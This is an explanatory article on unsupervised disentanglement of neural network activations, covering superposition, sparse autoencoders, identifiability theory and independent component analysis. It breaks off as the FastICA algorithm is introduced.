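# Evaluating unsupervised disentanglement of neural network representations, with independent component analysis and other baselines

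## What does it mean to disentangle a network's representations?

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and each layer computes a list for every token. This list, called the activation, is a vector that often has thousands of entries, each the output of one neuron. An activation encodes many variables at once, such as the language of the text, the tense of a verb or the mood of the writer, but rarely in separate entries. Disentangling a network's representations means rewriting the activation so that each of these variables has its own number.

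Single neurons are a poor guide to those variables. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The variables have different names in different fields. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including sources, latent variables, features and concepts. Here, "factor" covers all of these, and "concept" means a factor that has a human label, such as sentiment or tense.

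### Activations as weighted sums of directions

Most methods for pulling activations apart start from one equation:

x = As

Here x is the activation, s is the list of factor values, and each column of the matrix A is the direction of one factor, the pattern across neurons that the factor adds when present. The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its factor's value. It is therefore a linear function of the factors, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the factors themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

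Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two factors, sentiment along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and tense along the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Sentiment is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one, and tense is +1 for past and −1 for present. All four combinations are equally common, so both factors have unit variance and are uncorrelated.

| Sentiment | Tense | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
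| +1 | +1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

When a positive sentence changes from present to past tense, neuron 1 falls from 1.4 to 0.2 and neuron 2 rises from −0.2 to 1.4. Both neurons respond to both sentiment and tense. But the sentiment and tense directions are perpendicular and have length one, so rotating the axes by about 37 degrees undoes the mixing. After the rotation, 0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 recovers sentiment exactly, and −0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 recovers tense.

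Finding that rotation without labels is harder than checking it. The two neurons are uncorrelated and each has variance one, so principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, cannot distinguish one rotation from another. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the scores are as statistically independent as possible, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

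Klindt and colleagues tested the linear model on an image network. They added the activation for a picture of an elephant to the activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum came close to the activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sums matched clearly better than a baseline, while sums of raw pixels did not. This was a small test, but word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, have long shown similar arithmetic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak claim that some concepts have linear directions, but substantial counterexamples to the strong claim that all of them do. The linear model, x = As, is therefore an approximation, and any method that relies on it will miss whatever a network stores in another form.

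The equation also doesn't favor factors that line up with neurons. In some parts of a language model, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes factors more likely to align with single neurons. In the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, no operation treats the neuron axes specially, so a factor may lie along any direction.

### Disentangled, decodable and sparse

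Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give the usual intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one coordinate of the representation. They add that no formal definition is widely accepted, and *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that this is still the case. Part of the difficulty is that a one-to-one match requires both that each coordinate reflect one factor and that each factor have its own coordinate. If two coordinates both track tense and nothing else, they meet the first requirement but not the second. A decomposition is disentangled in the full sense when it meets both. The order and scale of the coordinates do not matter.

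Disentanglement is a stronger property than decodability. In the two-neuron layer, a simple classifier with weights 0.8 and 0.6 reads sentiment without error from the raw neurons, although neither neuron is a sentiment neuron. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, found the same gap in networks they trained to classify synthetic data with known factors. They varied the distribution of the factors and whether the output neurons could go negative. In every configuration, a linear map recovered the factors almost perfectly from the neurons, but single neurons matched single factors only when the factors were sparse and the neurons could not go negative. A high decodability score is therefore weak evidence that the coordinates are separate.

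People also confuse "disentangled" with "sparse", which means that most coordinates are zero for any given input. The rotated coordinates in the example above are perfectly disentangled but never zero. Coordinates can also be sparse without being disentangled, which is more worrying. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text that always contains exactly one of four factors, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first factor, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two factors, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two factors. The same team trained models in which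 only one neuron could be active at a time, about as sparse as a layer can get, and the neurons still did not become cleanly interpretable.

### More factors than neurons

Rotating a layer's activations yields only as many coordinates as the layer has neurons. A language model plausibly tracks far more factors than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more factors than the activation has dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces this idea to studies of word embeddings from 2016 on.

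Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in toy networks that had to represent five factors of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the factors were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each factor was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

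Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the factors' readings affect one another. If one factor is active with value 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0, and readings along the two far directions give −0.81. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A nonlinear step can remove it by subtracting a small amount from each reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only the active factor. This fails when two factors are active with value 1 and an inactive factor's direction lies between theirs. Their sum points exactly along the inactive direction with length 0.62, which is the same activation the middle factor would produce alone at strength 0.62. The scheme works only because such coincidences are rare when factors are rarely active.

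A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. If networks use these extra directions, a decomposition needs more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is called an overcomplete set. Neither PCA nor classical ICA can supply one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a key reason why the field moved away from dimensionality reduction.

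That reason depends on the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues stress remains unproven in large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, because they also occur without it in the two-neuron layer and in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding an overcomplete set of directions. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, break it into an encoder, a decoder and a loss. In symbols:

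z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU step). Its output z has one entry per latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as neurons. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one column of W_dec for each latent. This has the same form as x = As, except that the matrix has more columns than rows and there is an added offset.

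The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the latent activations, which favours reconstructions that use few latents. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but a count provides no gradient for training. Researchers usually also fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every latent activation and lengthening the columns to compensate. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input to the SAE.

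The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Raising it makes fewer latents fire at once, but the SAE then discards more information. Even very large SAEs lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which the output of an SAE with 16 million latents replaced one of GPT-4's activations, and the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

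Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and between 512 and 131,072 latents. One latent they examined closely responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds similarly. Exact methods for finding sparse codes exist, but they are slow. The team also worried that a very powerful method might extract factors that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as the layers it analyses.

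Still, the loss contains no term for disentanglement. SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity in the hope that this will separate the factors. The pentagon shows how this can fail. For the ambiguous activation, the penalty is 2 when the SAE uses the two factors that are really active and 0.62 when it uses the one that is not, so training favors the wrong answer. Barez and colleagues describe a related fault in real SAEs, where a latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word has absorbed part of its direction.

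### Decomposition and probing

SAEs, ICA and PCA are unsupervised: they find directions in a network's activations without labels. Someone then has to work out what each direction tracks, usually by looking at the text that activates it most.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish decomposition, which looks for the roles of given components, from probing, which looks for the components that fill given roles. A probe is a simple classifier, normally of the form ŷ = g(Wx + b), that researchers train on labelled examples to read a concept from an activation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version and found that classes became easier to separate in deeper layers.

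*Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe needs someone to choose the property beforehand, so it cannot find a factor that nobody thought of. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. An unsupervised method can find factors that nobody thought of, but it may split or merge the ones that people care about.

### Two tasks that share a name

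The word "disentanglement" comes from an older project, described in *Representation Learning* (2012), of training models whose representations separate the explanatory factors of the data, such as the light sources, shapes and materials in an image. Locatello and colleagues tested this approach by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, on seven image data sets whose factors were known in advance. In this kind of work, the researcher controls the training and can reshape the representation until it separates the factors.

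Interpretability researchers start from a network that already exists. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes their field, which simplifies a large network after training, from one that learns a representation from scratch. A decomposition of an existing network can be a good or bad description of how the network stores its factors, but it cannot change how it stores them.

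Evidence about training new models does not automatically apply to analyzing existing ones. Locatello and colleagues' experiments concern training new models, as does their proof that unsupervised learning needs extra assumptions. The main scores for disentanglement with known factors also come from work on that task. Comparisons of ICA with SAEs on language models, SAE benchmarks, random and supervised baselines, and steering (changing an activation along a direction and watching the output) all concern existing networks. Mueller and colleagues connect the two tasks by applying the older field's scores to SAEs on two existing language models. Locatello and colleagues' finding that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method is a warning for people who train SAEs, but it comes from image models.

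### Why evaluation is hard

Researchers can check a learned coordinate against the factors that generated a synthetic image. Nobody has a list of a language model's true factors, and it isn't clear what would belong on one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and leaned towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted this is slightly circular.

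Without the list, researchers use substitutes. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information in the SAE and the data, could rank runs with hundreds of active latents per token above sparser ones. They instead combined reconstruction error, the share of tokens on which latents fire, their own reading of the latents, and toy models with known factors.

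Another substitute is to build text around known concepts. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar that fixes the voice, tense, sentiment and domain of each one, which gives four concepts to check against. But a language model represents much more than these four concepts, so a latent that matches none of them may be an artefact of the SAE or may track a real factor that the data doesn't label.

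## Can latent factors be recovered without labels?

Factors are identifiable when the data, together with stated assumptions about how the data arose, determine them uniquely. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The two settings can't be distinguished from any number of flips, even with a better estimation method, because the model gives the same distribution of flips for both. A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never give the same distribution of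 data.

The data do not determine the order or units of latent factors, so the factors cannot be recovered uniquely. Researchers therefore call them identifiable "up to" changes such as reordering and rescaling.

| Identifiable up to | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Order and scale | Which coordinate is which, its units and its sign |
| Order and a separate invertible function of each factor | Also the shape of each scale, such as whether a coordinate holds s or s³ |
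| An invertible linear mix | Which weighted sums of the coordinates are the factors |

In the first two cases each factor still has its own coordinate, so the result is disentangled. An invertible linear mix guarantees only that a linear probe could recover every factor. Zhou and Klindt's networks often produced such a mix.

### Linear mixtures and the Gaussian problem

Suppose two factors are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian. Their joint density is

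p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian factors, s₁ and s₂, depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the factors is therefore a round cloud. Rotations don't change distances, so if a layer mixes the factors by rotating them, the activations have exactly the same distribution as the factors, and every pair of perpendicular axes fits the data equally well.

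Counting equations and unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian completely, and n variables have n(n + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances, but the mixing matrix has n² entries. With two factors, there are three equations for four unknowns.

Sentiment and tense in the two-neuron layer took only the values +1 and −1, so the activations there form the four corners of a square, which has visible axes. The two neurons are uncorrelated but not independent, because if neuron 1 is at 0.2, neuron 2 must be at 1.4. After the 37-degree rotation, the two coordinates are independent. Rotating the axes by a further 90 degrees also makes them independent, but that only swaps the factors and flips a sign.

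Let x = As, where A is invertible and the factors s are independent. If at most one factor is Gaussian, the factors are identifiable up to order and scale. Comon (1994) gave this general result in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, and Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) restate it in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*.

The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. PCA can first reduce the unknown mixing to a rotation. A wrong rotation then puts at least two factors into more than one output. For the outputs to be independent, both factors would have to be Gaussian, but the proof assumes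 that at most one is. When several factors are Gaussian, ICA can still separate the non-Gaussian ones, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other.

Hyvärinen and colleagues call the name "independent component analysis" slightly misleading because classical factor analysis also assumes independent factors. Factor analysis cannot determine their rotation, however, because it assumes they are Gaussian.

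### Nonlinear mixtures

The guarantee no longer holds when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that infinitely many solutions then always exist, and that they differ in more than trivial ways such as order and scale.

A construction that Darmois published in the 1950s shows why independence alone cannot identify the latent factors when they may be mixed nonlinearly. Suppose the data are two measurements, such as people's height and weight, and height is the first component. The second component is each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. But the same construction works starting from weight, or from some mixture of height and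 weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since any observed variable could count as a component if independence were the only test. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because applying a further function to each component can give it any distribution.

Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement. If the factors are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions that mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the joint distribution unchanged. The proof builds such a function in three steps:

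1. Turn each factor into a standard Gaussian, by finding the percentile of its value and then the Gaussian value at that percentile.
2. Rotate the result, using a matrix with no zero entries.
3. Undo the first step for each coordinate.

The rotation does not change the distribution because the variables are Gaussian when they are rotated. Suppose that brightness and size in a set of images are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees. An image with brightness 0.8 and size 0.6 gets the new coordinates 0.66 and 0.78. If only brightness changes, dropping to 0.5, both coordinates change and become 0.43 and 0.57. Yet over the whole set, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, like brightness and size.

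One image generator could take brightness and size as inputs, and another could take the new coordinates, convert them back to brightness and size, and draw the same picture. Both produce the same collection of images, so a method that uses only the images cannot identify which pair is the real one. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one pair, it is entangled with respect to the other.

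The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend further. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that Darmois's construction gives independent components even when the original factors were dependent. They conclude that when the examples are independent draws, no assumption about the distribution of the factors is enough by itself to recover them.

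### The experiment with 12,000 models

An impossibility theorem about arbitrary data leaves open whether methods work on the data people care about. Locatello and colleagues tested this in 2018 with variational autoencoders (VAEs). They compared six methods, each of which adds a penalty or a limit to the standard VAE loss to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method at six strengths, with 50 random seeds, on each of seven data sets, and scored the results on six disentanglement metrics. The factors in these data sets were independent and uniformly distributed, which should have suited methods designed to find independent factors.

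On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a bad setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

The penalties mostly had their intended direct effect. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and coordinates sampled using these became less correlated as the penalty grew. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and with most methods the means became more correlated.

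Such variation would matter less if one could pick out the good runs, so the team looked for ways to do this without labels. Reconstruction error, the training objective and other label-free quantities showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. The team also tried choosing the settings on one labelled data set and using them on another. They counted how often a model with the chosen settings, trained from a new seed, did at least as well as a model picked at random:

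| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random pick would score about 50%. The right-hand column applies to someone with a new, unlabelled data set, and the benefit there is small. The study covered only convolutional networks and mostly synthetic images. It also tested only six strengths per method, so other settings might have done better.

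Some of the models scored well even though, by the theorem, a penalty on dependence cannot distinguish the true factors from the rotated ones. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, attribute this success to the VAE's encoder, which adds noise to each coordinate separately. Earlier work had shown that this noise pushes the network towards a state in which small changes to different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions. Simon et al. removed this effect from a standard VAE by letting the encoder use a more flexible noise distribution, but kept the pressure towards independence. A disentanglement score with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a data set of simple 3D scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on a set of 2D shapes.

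### What restores identifiability

Each way around the impossibility results adds information about the factors or restricts the mixing.

**Auxiliary variables.** Suppose the data comes in segments, such as periods of time or subjects in a medical study, and the distribution of each factor changes between segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for a simple case, in which the log density of factor i in segment τ is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{τ,i} qᵢ(sᵢ) and only the number λ differs between segments. The log density of an observation x is the sum of these terms over all factors, plus a term for how the mixing stretches space. The stretching term is what makes nonlinear mixtures so difficult. But it is the same in every segment, so subtracting the log density in segment 0 removes it:

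log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (λ_{τ,i} − λ_{0,i}) qᵢ(sᵢ)

Researchers can estimate the left side from data. If there are more segments than factors, and the segments differ enough, these equations determine the functions qᵢ(sᵢ) up to an invertible linear mix. Linear ICA can then undo that mix, provided the factors are independent over the data as a whole. In the simplest models, qᵢ squares the factor, so the factor's sign is lost. Any observed variable that changes the distributions, such as a class label, can replace the segment.

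**Time structure and pairs.** If the factors are independent processes that vary smoothly over time, the first factor's current value must also be independent of the second factor's value at every earlier moment. Each time lag adds a condition that a false solution has to meet. Gresele and colleagues cite similar results for paired examples, which add a second, noisy view of the same factors.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that factors can be identified without auxiliary variables, up to order and a separate function of each factor, and under further conditions up to order and scale. The result relies on sparse mixing, meaning that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. SAEs instead assume that few factors are active at once. A factor whose direction involves most of a layer's neurons can satisfy the SAE assumption but violate the sparse-mixing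 assumption.

One can also restrict the nonlinear mixing functions. Buchholz and colleagues proved that independent factors are identifiable under conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, if at most one factor is Gaussian and the densities meet mild conditions. They also proved that restricting the functions to volume-preserving maps is not enough to make the factors identifiable.

Simon and colleagues drop the assumption that factors are independent. They require that different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions at every point, that every combination of factor values is possible, and that some technical conditions hold. Their example is the position of a ball on a pitch. Distance and angle from the centre satisfy the first requirement, and so do length and width coordinates. But on a rectangular pitch the greatest possible distance depends on the angle, so only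 length and width satisfy the second. They tested the theory on 720 invertible networks trained on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Networks with the perpendicularity constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while those without it consistently failed to, even though they fitted the data well. The team built the data to satisfy the assumptions, so the experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how often real factors meet those assumptions.

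*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recover latent factors approximately, using jumps in their density. For example, if objects appear much more often on the left half of the picture than on the right, at every height, the density of horizontal position jumps at the centre line. If every factor has such jumps, they form a grid parallel to the factors' axes. A smooth, invertible mixing bends the grid but cannot erase it, so a method that straightens the grid recovers the axes. This works for correlated factors and needs no auxiliary information, but it reveals only which grid cell each example belongs to, not where in the cell it lies.

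Locatello and colleagues' three-step function is not a counterexample here, because the theory allows only smooth functions. The curve that converts values to percentiles has a kink where the density jumps, so the resulting function isn't smooth.

Barin Pacela and colleagues turned the idea into a training penalty called Cliff. A smoothed estimate of the density turns each jump into a steep slope, or cliff. The penalty favours coordinates whose density has a few sharp cliffs in places that do not depend on the other coordinates. A further term stops the values from collapsing to a point. The methods were scored by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation between each true factor and its matched coordinate. On synthetic data, Cliff scored 94.1 out of 100, and a competing method that assumes all combinations of factors can occur scored 91.6. On images of two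 balls, where the factors were the balls' positions, the scores were 71.1 and 60.5.

The third test used the same 3D scenes as Simon and colleagues. Cliff scored 80.3 out of 100 for disentanglement, against 69.7 for a standard method without the new penalty. But the team used that score, which requires labels, to choose settings and seeds. The result shows that good solutions exist, but someone without labels might not find them. The score of 71.1 out of 100 on the balls is also a reminder that an identifiability theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the solution.

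### Does the theorem apply to a trained network?

The impossibility results apply when a researcher starts from raw observations and may unmix them with any nonlinear function. Decomposing a trained network with a linear map is a narrower task. The network has already computed the nonlinear part, and if x = As holds at some layer, only the matrix A is unknown. A linear map of those activations can then return only weighted sums of the factors. It could not, for instance, turn brightness and size into the 0.66 and 0.78 of the three-step construction, because that construction is nonlinear unless the factors are Gaussian.

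So the theorem does not rule out finding factors in activations without labels. Where the conditions of Comon's result hold, the factors can be recovered up to order and scale. A testable consequence is that, given enough data, ICA runs from different random starts should agree on the components, as long as each run finds the best solution. Agreement would not prove that the components are the right ones, though.

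However, s now stands for whatever variables the layer adds together. Suppose a network trained on the images has a layer that stores the entangled pair instead of brightness and size. The entangled coordinates are independent and uniform, so ICA would recover them perfectly, and no one could tell from the activations that neither is brightness or size. The nonlinear ambiguity still exists, but the network's training has resolved it, correctly or not, before the decomposition starts. The entangled pair is the correct answer for a researcher who wants to know how the network stores information, but a researcher who wants human concepts could not recover them from this layer with any linear method.

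Theory gives some reason to hope that training resolves the ambiguity well. When a network is trained to recognise which segment an example came from, its output scores are a linear function of its last hidden layer. If it is perfectly trained, the differences between scores match the log-density differences in the equation above, apart from a constant. If the hidden layer also has as many neurons as there are factors, it must therefore contain the functions qᵢ(sᵢ) up to a linear mix, the kind that linear ICA can undo. Zhou and Klindt's results are consistent with this argument, since a linear map recovered the factors almost perfectly from their classifiers.

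A language model's scores for the next token are also linear in its final activation, so the next token could take the place of the segment. But the argument would then require the factors behind text to be independent given the next token and to have densities of the special form above, and there is no obvious reason why they should meet either condition. The argument also covers only the last layer, whereas interpretability researchers often study the middle ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues list the identifiability of intermediate layers as a topic for future research.

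Superposition causes a separate problem because Comon's theorem requires an invertible A, and a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse. Even perfect knowledge of the directions would not determine the factor values, as the pentagon's ambiguous activation showed. To choose among the possible values, an SAE must also assume sparsity. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, and Hyvärinen and colleagues note that a probabilistic formulation of dictionary learning differs from ICA only in allowing noise and more components than dimensions. Some identifiability results exist for that case, but Comon's guarantee does not automatically apply.

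Choosing among SAEs trained with different sparsity weights and seeds raises the same problem that Locatello and colleagues had in picking good VAEs. Researchers can compare SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity without labels, but in the VAE experiment similar label-free measures predicted disentanglement poorly.

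## How does independent component analysis work?

Comon's theorem guarantees that a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors can be undone, and ICA is a procedure for undoing it. The tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces ICA with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. In a neural network, the neurons correspond to the microphones and the factors to the voices.

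The method subtracts the mean from the activations, rescales them so they vary equally in every direction, and then searches for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian.

### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts each neuron's average activation, so every neuron has mean zero. This only simplifies later formulas, and the mean can be added back at the end.

Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. A common way to do this is to run PCA, take the activation's score on each principal direction and divide it by the standard deviation of that score:

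x̃ = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

The columns of E are the principal directions, and D is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them.

The two-neuron layer is already white, because its factor directions are perpendicular and its factors have equal variance. Suppose instead that sentiment lay along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. PCA's first direction would be (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them, with variance 1.6. Its second would be perpendicular to that, with variance 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviations gives these two coordinates:

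(sentiment + tense)/√2 and (tense − sentiment)/√2

The coordinates are uncorrelated, but each is an equal mix of both factors. PCA cannot separate the factors any further, though a 45-degree rotation of the coordinates is all that is needed to recover them.

Whitening always reduces the problem to finding a rotation or reflection. Let Ã be the mixing matrix after whitening. If the factors are uncorrelated with variance one, the covariance of x̃ is ÃÃᵀ. Whitening makes that covariance the identity, and a square matrix with ÃÃᵀ = I can only rotate or reflect. For n neurons, this reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, or from a million to 499,500 with 1,000 neurons. This is why Hyvärinen and Oja describe whitening as half of the solution.

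Researchers often drop the principal directions with the least variance at this stage. This removes noise and makes overfitting less likely, but it may also remove factors that barely change the activations.

### Why mixtures look Gaussian

According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian under fairly mild conditions. The effect is visible with only a few variables. A single die is equally likely to show any number, but the most likely total of two dice is seven, and the distribution of the total of ten dice is close to a bell curve.

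A reading along any direction of the whitened activations is a weighted sum of the factors:

y = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …

The squares of the weights add up to one. If several weights are large, y is a mixture and tends to look Gaussian. If only one weight is non-zero, y is a single factor, up to sign. We don't know the weights, but we can measure how Gaussian y looks, so ICA searches for the directions where y looks least Gaussian.

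This argument is exact only when all the factors have the same distribution. For example, a mixture of a strongly non-Gaussian factor and a nearly Gaussian one is less Gaussian than the second factor alone. The search can still succeed because each factor is a local peak of non-Gaussianity, so turning slightly away from it makes the reading more Gaussian. With n factors there are 2n such peaks, since a factor and its negative are equally non-Gaussian.

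### Measuring non-Gaussianity with kurtosis

The simplest measure is excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean zero, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

where E means the average over the data. For a variable with variance one, this is just E[y⁴] − 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and negative for flat ones.

Excess kurtosis is easy to analyse because it adds up. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, the fourth power of their sum contributes a cross term, 6E[s₁²]E[s₂²], and the subtracted part contains exactly the same term, so the two cancel. Multiplying a variable by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. Therefore

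kurt(y) = q₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + q₂⁴ kurt(s₂)

Suppose sentiment and tense in the original two-neuron layer vary continuously instead of taking only the values −1 and +1, and each follows a Laplace distribution with variance one. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and an excess kurtosis of 3. The covariance of the neurons is still the identity, so PCA has no preferred axes. But the excess kurtosis is 3 along a true factor and only 3(0.8⁴ + 0.6⁴), about 1.62, along a neuron. The table shows excess kurtosis by direction for Laplace factors and for the original ±1 factors.

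| Angle from the sentiment direction | Kurtosis, Laplace factors | Kurtosis, ±1 factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (sentiment) | 3 | −2 |
| 15° | 2.63 | −1.75 |
| 30° | 1.88 | −1.25 |
| 37° (neuron 1) | 1.62 | −1.08 |
| 45° | 1.5 | −1 |
| 90° (tense) | 3 | −2 |

In both columns, the value is furthest from zero at the true factors and closest to zero halfway between them. Because the value can be negative, the search maximises its absolute value.

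Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) gives the example of 1,000 measurements with unit variance, one of which equals 10. That measurement alone adds 10 to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis is at least 7, more than twice that of a Laplace variable.

### Negentropy and log-cosh

A better-founded measure uses entropy, which describes how unpredictable a variable is. Among all variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Negentropy is the amount by which a variable falls short of it:

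J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y)

Here H is entropy and y_gauss is a Gaussian with the same variance as y. Negentropy is zero for a Gaussian and positive for any other distribution.

Negentropy also explains why searching for non-Gaussian directions amounts to searching for independent ones. The usual measure of dependence, mutual information, is the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only when they are independent. Rotating the coordinates leaves the joint entropy unchanged. The rotation that minimizes dependence therefore minimizes the sum of the separate entropies, which maximizes total negentropy.

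Computing negentropy requires the full density of y, which is hard to estimate. A classical shortcut uses the third and fourth powers:

J(y) ≈ E[y³]²/12 + kurt(y)²/48

Approximating negentropy from kurtosis can rank distributions in the wrong order. With variance one, the true negentropy is about 0.07 for a Laplace variable and 0.18 for a uniform variable, but the approximation gives 0.19 and 0.03.

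Hyvärinen and Oja recommend another approximation:

J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

Here ν is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and G is called the contrast function. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can be used to build a contrast. A popular choice is G(y) = log cosh y, which is close to y²/2 near zero but grows only about as fast as |y| further out. A measurement of 10 therefore adds 9.3 to the sum, instead of the 10,000 it would add to a sum of fourth powers.

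The average of log cosh y is about 0.37 for a Gaussian, 0.34 for a Laplace variable and 0.43 for a ±1 variable, so minimising this average finds heavy-tailed factors and maximising it finds flat ones. Papers differ on which to use. *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* (Le, Karpenko and colleagues) describes ICA as minimising log-cosh, while *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of language models, describes it as maximising log-cosh. Minimising is correct for heavy-tailed factors. The squared difference from the Gaussian average avoids the problem because it is large for both heavy-tailed and flat factors.

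### The FastICA algorithm

FastICA is the most widely used algorithm for this search. To find one component, it works as follows:

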